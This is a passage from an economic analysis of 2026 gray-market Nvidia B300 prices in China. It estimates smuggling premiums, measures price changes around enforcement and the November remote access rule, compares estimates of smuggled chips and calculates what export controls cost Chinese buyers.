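| Asking price is 20 million yuan | +318% |
| Asking price is 22.8 million yuan | +376% |
| Deal closes 31% below the asking price | +223% |
| Conversion at 7.3 yuan to the dollar | +311% |

(The 31 percent comes from the September contract. Part of it reflects later delivery, so it is a generous allowance for bargaining.)

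The low estimate of the premium is 209 percent, assuming an asking price of 20 million yuan including VAT, a 10 percent discount and an American price of $770,000. The high estimate is 580 percent, assuming 22.8 million yuan before VAT, no discount and an American price of $500,000. A premium between 250 and 450 percent seems most plausible, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. Even compared with the highest American listing price of $1.2 million, the Chinese buyer would pay about twice as much under the low estimate.

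This range assumes that the vendors can deliver genuine B300s. The most useful check would be a Chinese tax invoice from a completed sale, which shows the price before VAT, along with the server's full specification and serial number. The manufacturer could then confirm whether the machine is genuine and who first bought it. An invoice from September would also show whether buyers were paying closer to 10 million or 15 million yuan that month.

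Public procurement records could provide more prices, though so far they are hard to use. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identifies at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. They were worth 11.94 million yuan, or about 213,000 yuan each. A B300 in a 4-million-yuan server cost 500,000 yuan at the time, so either the average includes cheaper chips or the institutions paid much less than traders were asking. Prices for each model would show which explanation is right, but they are hard to separate out because, as C4ADS notes, buyers often hide restricted GPUs inside large orders for many products.

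The benchmark would be easier to fix, because American sales are legal. A researcher could ask ten American resellers and ten Shenzhen vendors in the same week to quote a price for the same server, with the same memory, delivery date and tax treatment, and record every answer, including refusals. The American half would take a few days and remove the largest source of error in the table.

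## What happened to prices when rules and enforcement changed

Comparing the same kind of price on two dates cancels out many of the errors in reported prices. If every Chinese quote for a server includes 13 percent tax, the premium is too high in both April and November, but the percentage rise in price between them is correct. Price changes around a dated event are also better evidence of cause than a single price. A premium of 80 percent could have many causes, but if it jumps only in the weeks after a new rule, the rule is a likely explanation.

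### The before-and-after method

A rise in the Chinese price alone is not enough, because prices may have risen everywhere for other reasons. The usual solution is to subtract the change in a market that the event did not affect, which economists call difference-in-differences. For prices it is easiest to work with ratios:

**Excess change = (price in China after ÷ before) ÷ (benchmark price after ÷ before) − 1**

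Suppose the rent for a GPU rises 20 percent in China, from $5 to $6, and 10 percent in the United States, from $4 to $4.40. The excess change in China is 1.20 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or about 9 percent.

The calculation gives the effect of the event only if the two prices would otherwise have moved in proportion, the event did not change the benchmark price, and buyers did not expect the event. Buyers who expected it would have bid prices up beforehand. In 2026 there is reason to doubt all three assumptions.

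### Spring 2026: the Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors announced the arrest of a Supermicro co-founder over an alleged server-smuggling scheme. Industry sources told Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, that B300 prices in China had been climbing since early in the year and rose sharply once the gray market came under pressure. Between late 2025 and the end of April, the price of an eight-GPU server in China rose 75 percent, from about 4 million yuan to 7 million. The American price rose 10 percent, from about $500,000 to $550,000.

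If the Chinese price had risen 10 percent, as the American price did, it would have reached 4.4 million yuan. The actual price was 2.6 million yuan higher, and that gap is 87 percent of the total increase. The excess change is 59 percent, or 25 percent if the April price was 5.5 million yuan, the bottom of the range that 财经杂志 reported.

Some of this apparently large effect of enforcement may be due to growth in demand, which the American server price reflects poorly. SemiAnalysis observed that Nvidia and TSMC, which makes its chips, had barely raised their prices during the boom even though customers would have paid more. When demand surges, Nvidia's customers wait longer, while a trader in Shenzhen sells to the highest bidder. The gap between the two prices would therefore have widened that spring even if smuggling had continued exactly as before.

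Demand was also surging. Morgan Stanley, cited in the same Reuters story, said that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen had each reported processing six to seven times as much text in February and March as in December. Outside China, the B200's rent on the Ornn index rose 114 percent, from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026). He linked the timing to the release of new frontier models.

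The estimate of what enforcement did depends almost entirely on which of these changes one subtracts:

| Benchmark | Its change | Expected price in China | Excess if the price was 7 million yuan | Excess if it was 5.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.0 million yuan | +75% | +38% |
| US server price | +10% | 4.4 million | +59% | +25% |
| One-year H100 rent, from its October 2025 low | +40% | 5.6 million | +25% | −2% |
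| B200 spot rent, early March to late April | +114% | 8.6 million | −18% | −36% |

Spot rents probably overstate the growth in demand. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*, which draws on deals that large customers negotiated privately, put the average B200 rent in April at $3.82, 27 percent below the listed price of $5.24. A server also earns rent for years, so if buyers expect the shortage to ease, its price should rise by a smaller percentage than current rents.

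The one-year H100 contract is the best of the three benchmarks because it responds to demand, unlike Nvidia's prices, and is less erratic than a spot rent. Measured against it, the excess was between zero and 25 percent, so most of the spring increase would have happened without the crackdown.

Even 25 percent may be too much to attribute to the prosecution. No published Chinese price quote dates from the days just before the arrest, so the comparison includes two or three months before it, when the prosecution could not have affected prices. Reuters' sources also blamed buyers' uncertainty about whether H200 exports would provide a legal alternative. The top of the price range for A100 servers, most of which were already in China, tripled between late 2025 and June. B300 prices rose no more than A100 prices, although a crackdown on new smuggling should have raised them more.

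One highly publicized prosecution had little visible effect on prices, but that doesn't show that the export ban itself had little effect. Because the ban limits supply, a surge in demand raises prices more in China than elsewhere, and the difference is a cost of the ban already in place.

### Prices in the months between

A useful check is to apply the same method to months with no major new rule. If prices jump just as much then, a jump after a new rule isn't very informative. The table converts the quoted B300 prices into average monthly increases. (Some of the quotes were minimums and the dates are approximate, so the rates are rough.)

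| Period in 2026 | Price in China, million yuan | Average monthly rise |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to late April | 4 to 7 | 13% |
| Late April to late June | 7 to 8 | 8% |
| Late June to early August | 8 to 12 | 34% |
| Early August to October 10 | 12 to 17 | 17% |
| October 10 to late November | 17 to 20–22.8 | 12–22% |

The steepest increase came in the summer, not right after the March arrest or the November rule. Investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia had closed some smuggling routes by that summer, so there was some enforcement then too. Ferreira reported the $3.4 million server a week after the remote access rule took effect, but that price is weak evidence of the rule's effect. The last two rows show that prices were already rising about 17 percent a month before the rule and kept rising at roughly that rate afterward.

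Buyers may have anticipated the rule. Since August, US officials had been compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, and anyone who expected restrictions on those rentals had a reason to buy a server early. Some vendors may also have given their November quotes before the rule took effect. Rents are a better measure of the rule's effect than server prices because they depend less on expectations.

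### November 2026: a quota, then a rule

Two measures arrived within about two weeks:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| End of October | Liquid Compute's B300 index is at $7.72 per GPU-hour |
| November 3 | The Financial Times reports Nvidia's 51 percent requirement |
| November 12 | Reuters reports that Chinese companies are hurrying to reserve capacity abroad |
| November 16 | BIS announces the remote access rule |
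| November 19 | The rule takes effect |
| November 24 | Liquid Compute's B300 index is at $7.19 |
| November 25 | CNBC reports that sellers are offering thousands of B300s |
| December 21 | Last day for shipments already under way on November 19 to arrive |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers already serving large Chinese customers need a license |

Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). It reportedly gave the instruction verbally, through its sales force and regional teams, and applied it only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this when the news agency AFP asked.

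Such a quota works like a tax on Chinese customers. Suppose a new data center in Malaysia must earn an average of $7 per GPU-hour to break even. If all its tenants were Chinese, it could charge each of them $7. Under the quota it also needs non-Chinese tenants, and if those tenants will pay only $6.50, the Chinese tenants have to pay $7.52. If the non-Chinese tenants will pay only $6, the Chinese rent rises to $8.04.

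The data center may also fail to find enough other tenants at any reasonable price. A Singapore company complained to the Financial Times that there were too few non-Chinese customers outside the United States, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026) in *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务*. In that case the data center has to turn new Chinese customers away, and no higher rent appears in any index.

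The remote access rule put occupied GPUs back on the market, whereas the quota did not because it left existing leases in place. 赵 reports that SemiAnalysis estimated that about 300 megawatts of capacity previously rented to overseas customers was available to new tenants. That is roughly 143,000 GPUs at the power consumption of a GB300 cluster.

Servers not yet installed also came up for sale. Stan reports that Jack Duhamel, the president of GPU Mart, told CNBC that the rule directly caused the surge and that one seller had given it as the reason for selling. Two other people said that the chips had been meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers already on order there, and that banks had paused loans for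 related projects.

In November, Liquid Compute's B300 rent fell 7 percent, while B300 rents inside China reportedly rose nearly 10 percent from the middle of the month.

### Why opposite movements suggest a barrier

If Chinese companies could freely rent GPUs in Malaysia, arbitrage would keep rents in Johor and Shanghai close together. A surge in demand from AI agents would therefore raise rents in both places, and a surplus of new chips would lower them.

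Rents in two markets can move apart only if something stops customers from switching to the cheaper one. In November, rents moved as one would expect if switching had suddenly become harder. Data centers abroad lost Chinese tenants and had to find others, while the tenants who lost access had to compete for servers in China.

The direction of the price change also helps separate the effects of the new policy's two parts. Stopping GPU shipments to Southeast Asia should eventually raise rents there by reducing supply, while excluding Chinese tenants should lower them by reducing demand. Asian data centers had spare capacity in late November and were "trying to broker it into the US," as Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, told Bloomberg. So the loss of tenants evidently mattered more than the loss of shipments in the first few weeks.

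Chinese and foreign rents could drift apart briefly without any new barrier, because many rental contracts last a year or more and companies can't move a large workload in a week. Two published changes over a few weeks are also very little data. The evidence that a barrier exists is still strong, because Chinese customers were paying more while cheaper B300s stood idle abroad. It is less certain how much of the barrier is due to the November rule, and the estimate of the barrier's size in dollars is a rough guess.

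### The benchmark moved too

Because the rule pushed spare Asian capacity onto the American market, it affected both prices in the comparison, and the before-and-after method breaks down.

Suppose a B300 rents for $8 an hour in both China and America. After a new rule, it rents for $8.80 in China and $7.44 in America. The gap is $1.36, of which 80 cents is the increase for Chinese customers and 56 cents is the saving for American customers. The full $1.36 measures how much the policy disadvantages Chinese AI companies relative to American ones, while the 80 cents measures how much it raised Chinese costs.

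One way around the problem is to compare each rent with its own earlier trend. Liquid Compute's B300 rent had risen from $4.55 to $7.72 in about 11 months, or 5 percent a month, and Stan Jain described the increase as steady. Customers were still competing hard for Blackwell chips before the rule. Zhao reports that when Nebius auctioned some of its capacity, customers paid 15 to 20 percent more than its previous highest price.

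If the trend had continued, the rent outside China would have been about $8.02 on November 24, but it was 10 percent lower. If Chinese rents had been following the same trend, they would have risen by 3 or 4 percent in three weeks, which leaves a reported rise of about 6 percent to explain. On these assumptions, nearly two thirds of the widening in the gap came from lower rents outside China.

That split could be quite wrong, since nobody has published a series of Chinese B300 rents over time. Still, it suggests that in the first weeks the rule helped other customers at least as much as it hurt those renting in China. Chinese rents may not reflect the effect on the companies hit hardest, if they gave up a large cluster abroad and found nothing to replace it.

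### What screening adds to a ban on shipments

A ban on shipments restricts where the chips can go but not who can use them, so without screening of users, a Chinese company could leave the chips abroad and take its data to them.

*中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅), describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. If each server had eight GPUs and the rent was $3 per GPU-hour, a month cost about $5.3 million. The four plane tickets added little to that, but colleagues had started preparing for the trip eight weeks earlier. Companies later switched to using the servers remotely.

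By 2025, according to the same article, data centers in Johor were running 900 megawatts of computing equipment, up from 10 megawatts in 2021. It gives an estimate that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, three quarters of it in Southeast Asia. Much of the demand that the shipment ban kept out of the American and Chinese markets had apparently moved to Malaysia and its neighbors.

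This limits how much a shipment ban can raise rents by itself. Offshore rents were $7.19 an hour, and adding 50 cents for the inconvenience put the ceiling on Chinese rents at $7.69. Screening removes this ceiling for the customers it excludes. A new owner paying the late-November server price would need $17.69 an hour to break even, so rents could rise by as much as $10 from $7.69 before it made sense to buy another server just to rent it out.

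So far they have risen far less than that. Most existing tenants don't have to leave until February 17, and can stay longer if their data center gets a license by then. Chinese owners who bought servers cheaply can still make a profit at much lower rents. SemiAnalysis' estimate of 300 megawatts also implies that most offshore capacity had not yet come back onto the market. Even if all 143,000 GPUs were as powerful as a B300, they would equal only about a third of the million H100 equivalents.

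Companies have been stricter than the law requires. Stan describes some chip sellers refusing to supply any cloud company that rents to Chinese firms, even though the rule allows small rentals. For example, a cloud company that rents 200 of its 10,000 GPUs to Chinese start-ups could legally keep them as customers. But if they bring in 2 percent of its revenue and keeping them means it can't buy new chips, it will almost certainly drop them.

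Small Chinese companies could lose access even though the rule was aimed at much larger ones, because a nervous supplier can refuse Chinese customers entirely. This private screening is hard to measure from prices, and it makes the rule's effect harder to predict from its text.

Screening would do little without a ban on shipments. If a Chinese company could import B300s freely, it would not need a data center in Johor to accept it as a customer. Because each measure makes the other more effective, any division of the premium between them would be arbitrary. A better measure of what screening adds is the change in Chinese rental prices when offshore rental closes while the shipment ban stays in place. The first estimate of that change is about 6 percent, based on a few weeks of a transition period.

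The effect may also differ by type of work. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them for users abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If they do, rents should rise more for large linked clusters in China than for single servers, which most published quotes cover.

### Prices paid by Chinese customers abroad

The most direct test of screening would compare what Chinese customers paid to rent the same GPU offshore in October and in December. Only a few prices from before the rule are public, and none from after it. Tencent's payments to Datasection cover an unknown period, and the H200 dealer's $2.68 per GPU-hour may have been for servers in China.

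A rental price can't be calculated from Moonshot AI's abandoned $150 million Indonesian deal either, because the number of B300s involved is not public. At $7.72 per GPU-hour over three years, $150 million would rent about 740 GPUs, roughly three times what the rule allows a data center to supply to Chinese customers without a license. The deal would have fallen below that limit only if Moonshot had paid more than $625,000 per chip, so the data center would have needed a license.

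For a customer like this, the rule mainly removes the offer to rent rather than raising the price. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. At $7.19 per GPU-hour, that amount would rent about 67,000 GPUs for three years. Some of the business may only be waiting for a license, and some may involve older chips at lower rents, but the total gives a better idea of the disruption than a 7 percent fall in an index.

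Prices from after the rule could also mislead, because the customers will be different. Suppose that, of the GPUs a data center rented to Chinese companies, 90 percent went to large laboratories at $6 an hour and the rest to start-ups at $8, for an average of $6.20. The laboratories then leave, and the data center, which has spare GPUs, cuts the start-ups' rent to $7.40. The average Chinese rent has risen 19 percent, although every remaining customer pays less. A fair comparison would have to follow customers of the same size on contracts of the same length.

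### A wider glut, or a rush before the deadline?

Rents outside China might have fallen in November even without the rule. SemiAnalysis's own index showed B300 and GB300 contract rents falling 10 percent that month, and the firm named two other sources of new supply. An Nvidia program with several cloud companies is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out on short leases. Both projects are much larger than the 300 megawatts released by the rule.

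Most of that capacity will arrive in 2027, but a customer negotiating a lease in November can already bargain with it. If Liquid Compute's index fell in proportion to the new supply, the rule would account for only a third of the 53-cent fall (18 cents) excluding SpaceX, or 8 percent (4 cents) including it. The true share is probably higher, because capacity available immediately should affect prices more than capacity promised for next year.

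赵 reports that the earlier prices may also have been unrealistic, because five-year contracts had left little trade in leases of under three years. SemiAnalysis saw the November fall as a correction to a proper market price once trading picked up again. The Information instead described a surplus large enough to test the assumption that demand for Nvidia's chips is unlimited.

A general glut should lower rents for other chips as well. EconoTimes reported that in the week to November 28, rents fell 5.7 percent for the B300 but rose 4.7 percent for the B200, 2.1 percent for the H100 and 14.7 percent for the H200. The index behind these figures has an unexplained method and some odd prices, so they are weak evidence, but they fit a surplus concentrated in the chip that Chinese customers had been renting abroad. New B300 orders were also still taking 26 to 40 weeks.

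Rents rose in China, which is the bigger problem for the glut explanation. If chips had become abundant and nothing else had changed, Chinese companies would have rented some of them.

Stockpiling could explain that increase. According to three anonymous Reuters sources cited in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), a major Chinese cloud company had discussed locking in capacity overseas, and others had already contacted data centers. The companies feared that Congress would pass the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict cloud access. Companies worried about losing their servers abroad might also have hurried to rent servers at home.

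A rush abroad would have pushed offshore rents up before the rule and made the later fall look larger. It probably had little effect on the $7.72 starting point, since that dates from almost two weeks before the Reuters report. Daily figures for the first half of November would show whether rents peaked in between.

Chinese demand was also growing for other reasons. 虎嗅 reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had passed 200 million daily users and that serving users was taking capacity away from training. It also reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its K3 model because it was short of computing power. If so, some of the November increase in rents would have happened under any rules.

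The explanations differ in what they predict:

| Explanation | B300 rents outside China | B300 rents in China | Rents for other chips outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New barrier | Fall | Rise and stay high | Fall less than the B300 |
| Wider glut | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Stockpiling | Rise before the rule, then fall | Rise, then fall back | Little change |
| Growth in Chinese demand | Rise | Rise | Rise |
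| Reported in late November | Fell | Rose | Rose |

A new barrier fits the reported price changes best. New supply probably added to the fall outside China, and growing demand probably added to the rise inside it. Stockpiling is the hardest alternative to rule out, because it would produce the same pattern for the first few weeks.

Rents in the spring of 2027 should distinguish between the two explanations. If Chinese companies were mainly stockpiling, rents in China should ease after the February 17 deadline, when there is no more reason to hurry. If the barrier is the main cause, the deadline will force more tenants out of foreign data centers, and Chinese rents should rise again. The result will be harder to interpret if Washington grants many licenses or Beijing lets the H200s waiting in Hong Kong into the mainland, since either would lower Chinese rents.

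## Prices set beside estimates of how many chips got through

A B300 server in Shenzhen probably cost 3.5 to 5.5 times the American price in late November 2026. That price is roughly what the last buyer was willing to pay, and we can't tell from it whether 500 servers arrived that month or 5,000. Working out how much computing power the controls denied to Chinese companies also requires an estimate of how many servers arrived.

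### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips as they arrive. Researchers either extrapolate from known cases or look for gaps in trade and supply-chain data.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of about 140,000 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown and calculates the total, to see how widely the totals vary. They also found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The listings are a weak check on the estimate because several brokers may advertise the same server.

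Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips that got through export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Because newer chips are faster, Epoch also converts the count into H100 equivalents, based on how many 8-bit calculations each chip can do per second. That gives 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

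Epoch averages two calculations. The first starts with about 282,000 H100 equivalents that prosecutors or journalists describe as diverted or missing, then adds an allowance for undetected smuggling, which heavily affects the result. For example, if 200,000 of the reported H100 equivalents reached China, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, but 2 million at a rate of 10 percent. Epoch considers detection rates across that range plausible and uses a median of 25 percent.

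The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. At middle values from these ranges, 75 vendors would each sell 1,560 chips, for a total of 117,000. Epoch also assumes that about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass these vendors, which raises the total to 143,000. This is very close to CNAS's figure, but Epoch's ranges come from CNAS.

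Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89 percent of the reported diversions. In late 2025, Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, but Nvidia later reported finding "substantially" all of them in additional warehouses (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the reported diversions fall to about 171,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch's model allows for this by letting the Megaspeed figure go as low as zero.

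ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower median of 452,000 H100 equivalents, using CNAS's figure for 2024 and a new simulation for 2025. News of the Supermicro case alone raised the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch and ChinaTalk both build on CNAS's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, excluding models that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's model of where every AI chip is made and where it ends up. Nanos and colleagues explain that factories consistently ship far more GPUs than data centers outside China report having installed. The estimate has no range, and the model is available only to subscribers.

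Converting gigawatts to chips adds more uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* equates the gigawatt figure with up to 1.5 million GPUs, at one kilowatt each. At the 2.1 kilowatts per GPU that SemiAnalysis uses for GB300 clusters, the same power would supply about 714,000 GPUs.

| Estimate of smuggled chips | Period | Central figure | Range |
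|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents (466,000 chips) | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 714,000–1.5 million chips | None given |

Trade statistics offer a partial check. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. But China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so any server that passes through Malaysia adds to the gap. Average prices are better evidence. According to Nanos and colleagues, servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. They count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, much of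 it direct imports into China.

At $550,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 20,000 servers, or 160,000 GPUs. Licensed chips explain little of the $11 billion, because Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had reached mainland China by November, worth about $1.1 billion at the official price of $220,000 per server. Adding the 160,000 GPUs to Epoch's median for earlier years gives 626,000, not far below the lower conversion of SemiAnalysis's figure. This sum is crude because it adds a partial count to a modeled total.

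Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

Direct documentation covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026) counted only chips named explicitly in six months of government records and available trade data, and warns that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

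### Chips used from abroad

None of these totals include chips that Chinese companies rent offshore. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's breakdown leads to a similar share:

| Source of computing power | H100 equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |
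| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 36% |

Smuggling and remote access come to 52 percent here, but smuggling makes up only 16 percentage points of that. Offshore rental was generally legal until the remote access rule took effect, so "almost half" is a poor measure of how often companies broke the law.

Remote access is also the least certain part of the total. ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100 equivalents, which puts the combined share between 44 and 62 percent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives wider bounds of 670,000 and 9 million, the higher of which would raise the combined share to 87 percent. That upper bound reflects how much capacity could be available to Chinese customers, so the real figure is probably far lower, but cloud companies don't publish it.

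A separate ChinaTalk calculation, based on the computing power that Chinese models would need, also gave a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. This supports the total but not the split between smuggled, rented and domestic chips.

### Four combinations of price and quantity

Whether a quantity is high depends on what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Epoch's 660,000 H100 equivalents exceed China's legal imports of foreign chips but were only about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. With that in mind, a premium and a quantity can combine in four ways:

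| | Few chips arrive | Many chips arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Low premium** | Demand is weak, or buyers have good substitutes | The controls leak and add little to buyers' costs |
| **High premium** | The controls keep out most of the chips that companies want | The controls leak, but supply still falls well short of demand |

The B300 in late 2025 came close to having both a small markup and a high estimate of chips smuggled. It cost 13 percent more in China than in America, about the same as the sales tax, and Epoch's median estimate is that 280,000 restricted chips of all types were smuggled that year. The A100 in June 2023 may have had a large markup while few chips got through, since it cost twice the usual price and vendors could get only small numbers. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) estimated that smugglers could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried.

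By 2024 the A100 was nearer the top left. Sellers were charging only slightly more than the foreign price, and Epoch's assumptions imply that smugglers brought in about 29,000 A100s, compared with 140,000 Hopper chips. Many customers probably preferred the newer chips, so the small number of smuggled A100s is not a sign that enforcement was effective.

The B300 in late 2026 belongs in the bottom right if anything like 20,000 servers arrived during the year.

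If enforcement cuts supply, the price should rise and the number of chips getting through should fall, whereas growing demand should raise both. The trade figures suggest that quantities rose in 2026, which points to demand, but the $11 billion covers more countries than Juniewicz's estimate for 2024–25. An annual total can also hide a fall in the second half of the year, after investigations in Malaysia and Taiwan closed some routes.

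### What the controls cost Chinese buyers

The total cost has two parts: the extra money companies pay for the chips they buy, and the value they lose by not buying others. Suppose Chinese companies bought 20,000 smuggled B300 servers in 2026 and paid an average of $1.65 million, three times the American price of $550,000. They paid an extra $1.1 million per server, or $22 billion in all. (Both numbers are rough. Quotes ranged from just under two to more than five times the American price between April and November, and large buyers probably paid less than the quotes.)

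Price data never include the second part, the loss to companies that don't buy because the price is too high. A company that values a server at $1 million would gain $450,000 by buying it for $550,000. At $1.65 million, the company doesn't buy the server and loses that gain.

The number of such companies depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 percent price increase cuts purchases by about 0.5 percent. With an elasticity of 2, it cuts them by about 2 percent. If the elasticity is the same at every price:

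**Servers wanted at the American price = servers bought × (Chinese price ÷ American price)^elasticity**

At three times the American price, an elasticity of 0.5 gives 20,000 × √3, or about 34,600 servers, and an elasticity of 2 gives 20,000 × 9, or 180,000. The lost value is what each server was worth to its buyer minus $550,000, added up over all the missing purchases.

| | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 2 |
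|---|---|---|
| Extra paid for 20,000 servers | $22.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| Purchases that never happened | 14,600 servers | 160,000 servers |
| Average loss on each of those | $403,000 | $275,000 |
| Total value of lost purchases | $5.9 billion | $44.0 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$27.9 billion** | **$66.0 billion** |
| Share of wanted servers that companies got | 58% | 11% |

The price and the number of servers sold are the same in both columns, but the controls blocked 42 percent of the purchases companies wanted to make in one case and 89 percent in the other.

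The high elasticity is hard to believe over such a large price change, because it implies that Chinese companies would have spent $99 billion on B300s in one year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent's $35 billion order for weaker, legal Nvidia cards suggests a figure in between. If they had spent that money on B300 servers at the American price instead, they would have bought another 64,000. Total demand would then have been about 84,000 servers, which implies an elasticity of 1.3 and a total cost of $43 billion. This estimate could easily be too high, because the companies may have wanted some of the weaker cards even if they could have bought B300s.

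Elasticity matters much less when the premium is small. Suppose the 280,000 chips in Epoch's median estimate for 2025 all came in B200 servers that cost $300,000 in America and 50 percent more in China. The total cost would be $5.8 billion with the low elasticity and $7.9 billion with the high one.

If the controls cut purchases in half, the premium needed to match demand to supply is 300 percent when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, but only 41 percent when it is 2. A modest premium can therefore accompany a large loss of computing power if many buyers turn to something else when the price rises.

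Companies usually need time to find substitutes. A company whose software depends on Nvidia chips may have no choice but to pay in a given month, but over several years it can adapt, as Tencent did when it trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes how Tencent used less precise arithmetic and divided the model across many GPUs to get more out of the weaker chip. Demand should therefore become more elastic over time, so the premium could fall even if no more chips get through.

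The $66 billion or $27.9 billion is also a cost to the buyers, not to China as a whole. If Chinese traders keep half of the extra $22 billion, the cost to China is $11 billion lower in either case.

The $12.58 billion of delayed or canceled cloud business that AIAIAI.FYI reports is lost spending. To calculate the cost of losing offshore rental, we would need to know how much more the computing was worth to companies than they would have paid for it. If a company would have paid $100 million for computing worth $120 million to it, canceling the contract costs it $20 million.

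### Large flows at high prices

Critics of the controls emphasize the number of chips that got through. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* compared the controls to Swiss cheese and argued that they had limited China only on paper. Gupta and colleagues argued that hardware controls are futile because Chinese companies obtain restricted chips and also build strong models on weaker ones.

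The critics are clearly right when smuggling is measured against an early goal. CNAS wrote in 2023 that it should ideally stay in the tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single AI laboratory needs. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is hundreds of times higher, and even the low end of CNAS's later estimate for 2024, 10,000 chips, is far above the goal.

But the same CNAS analysis also argued for fighting smuggling because it would make laboratories spend more to keep pace with the United States, even if they still got enough chips. The premium of several hundred percent in late 2026 has that effect on anyone buying a B300. In late 2025, the premium was about the size of the sales tax, so the controls were barely raising buyers' costs.

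Supporters of the controls also point out that China has far less computing power than the United States. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls should be judged by this gap. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) equates more than 450,000 smuggled chips with one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the computing power of the largest American cloud companies.

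The gap alone doesn't prove that the controls caused it. Epoch also finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought far fewer chips even without the controls. But the high prices are evidence that the controls contributed, because Chinese companies would not have bid up the price of a B300 server to several times what it cost in America if they had simply wanted less computing power.

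Prices can be high even when many chips are smuggled in, if smuggling routes can't expand as fast as demand. In the example above, 20,000 servers arrived in a year, enough for dozens of 4,000-GPU clusters, but companies wanted at least 34,600 at the American price. The controls didn't stop those 20,000 servers, but they did make it extremely expensive to get another one.

Timing is another explanation. The 1.5 gigawatts of chips built up over several years, and many of them probably arrived when premiums were small. A November 2026 quote reflects the difficulty of buying one more server that month. The controls could have leaked badly in 2025 and worked much better a year later without the total falling.

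If smugglers could bring in as many B300s as anyone wanted at a modest cost, competition would have pushed the price down to that cost. The high prices in late 2026 are therefore good evidence that restricted chips were no longer flowing freely, but they are not evidence that few had arrived before then.

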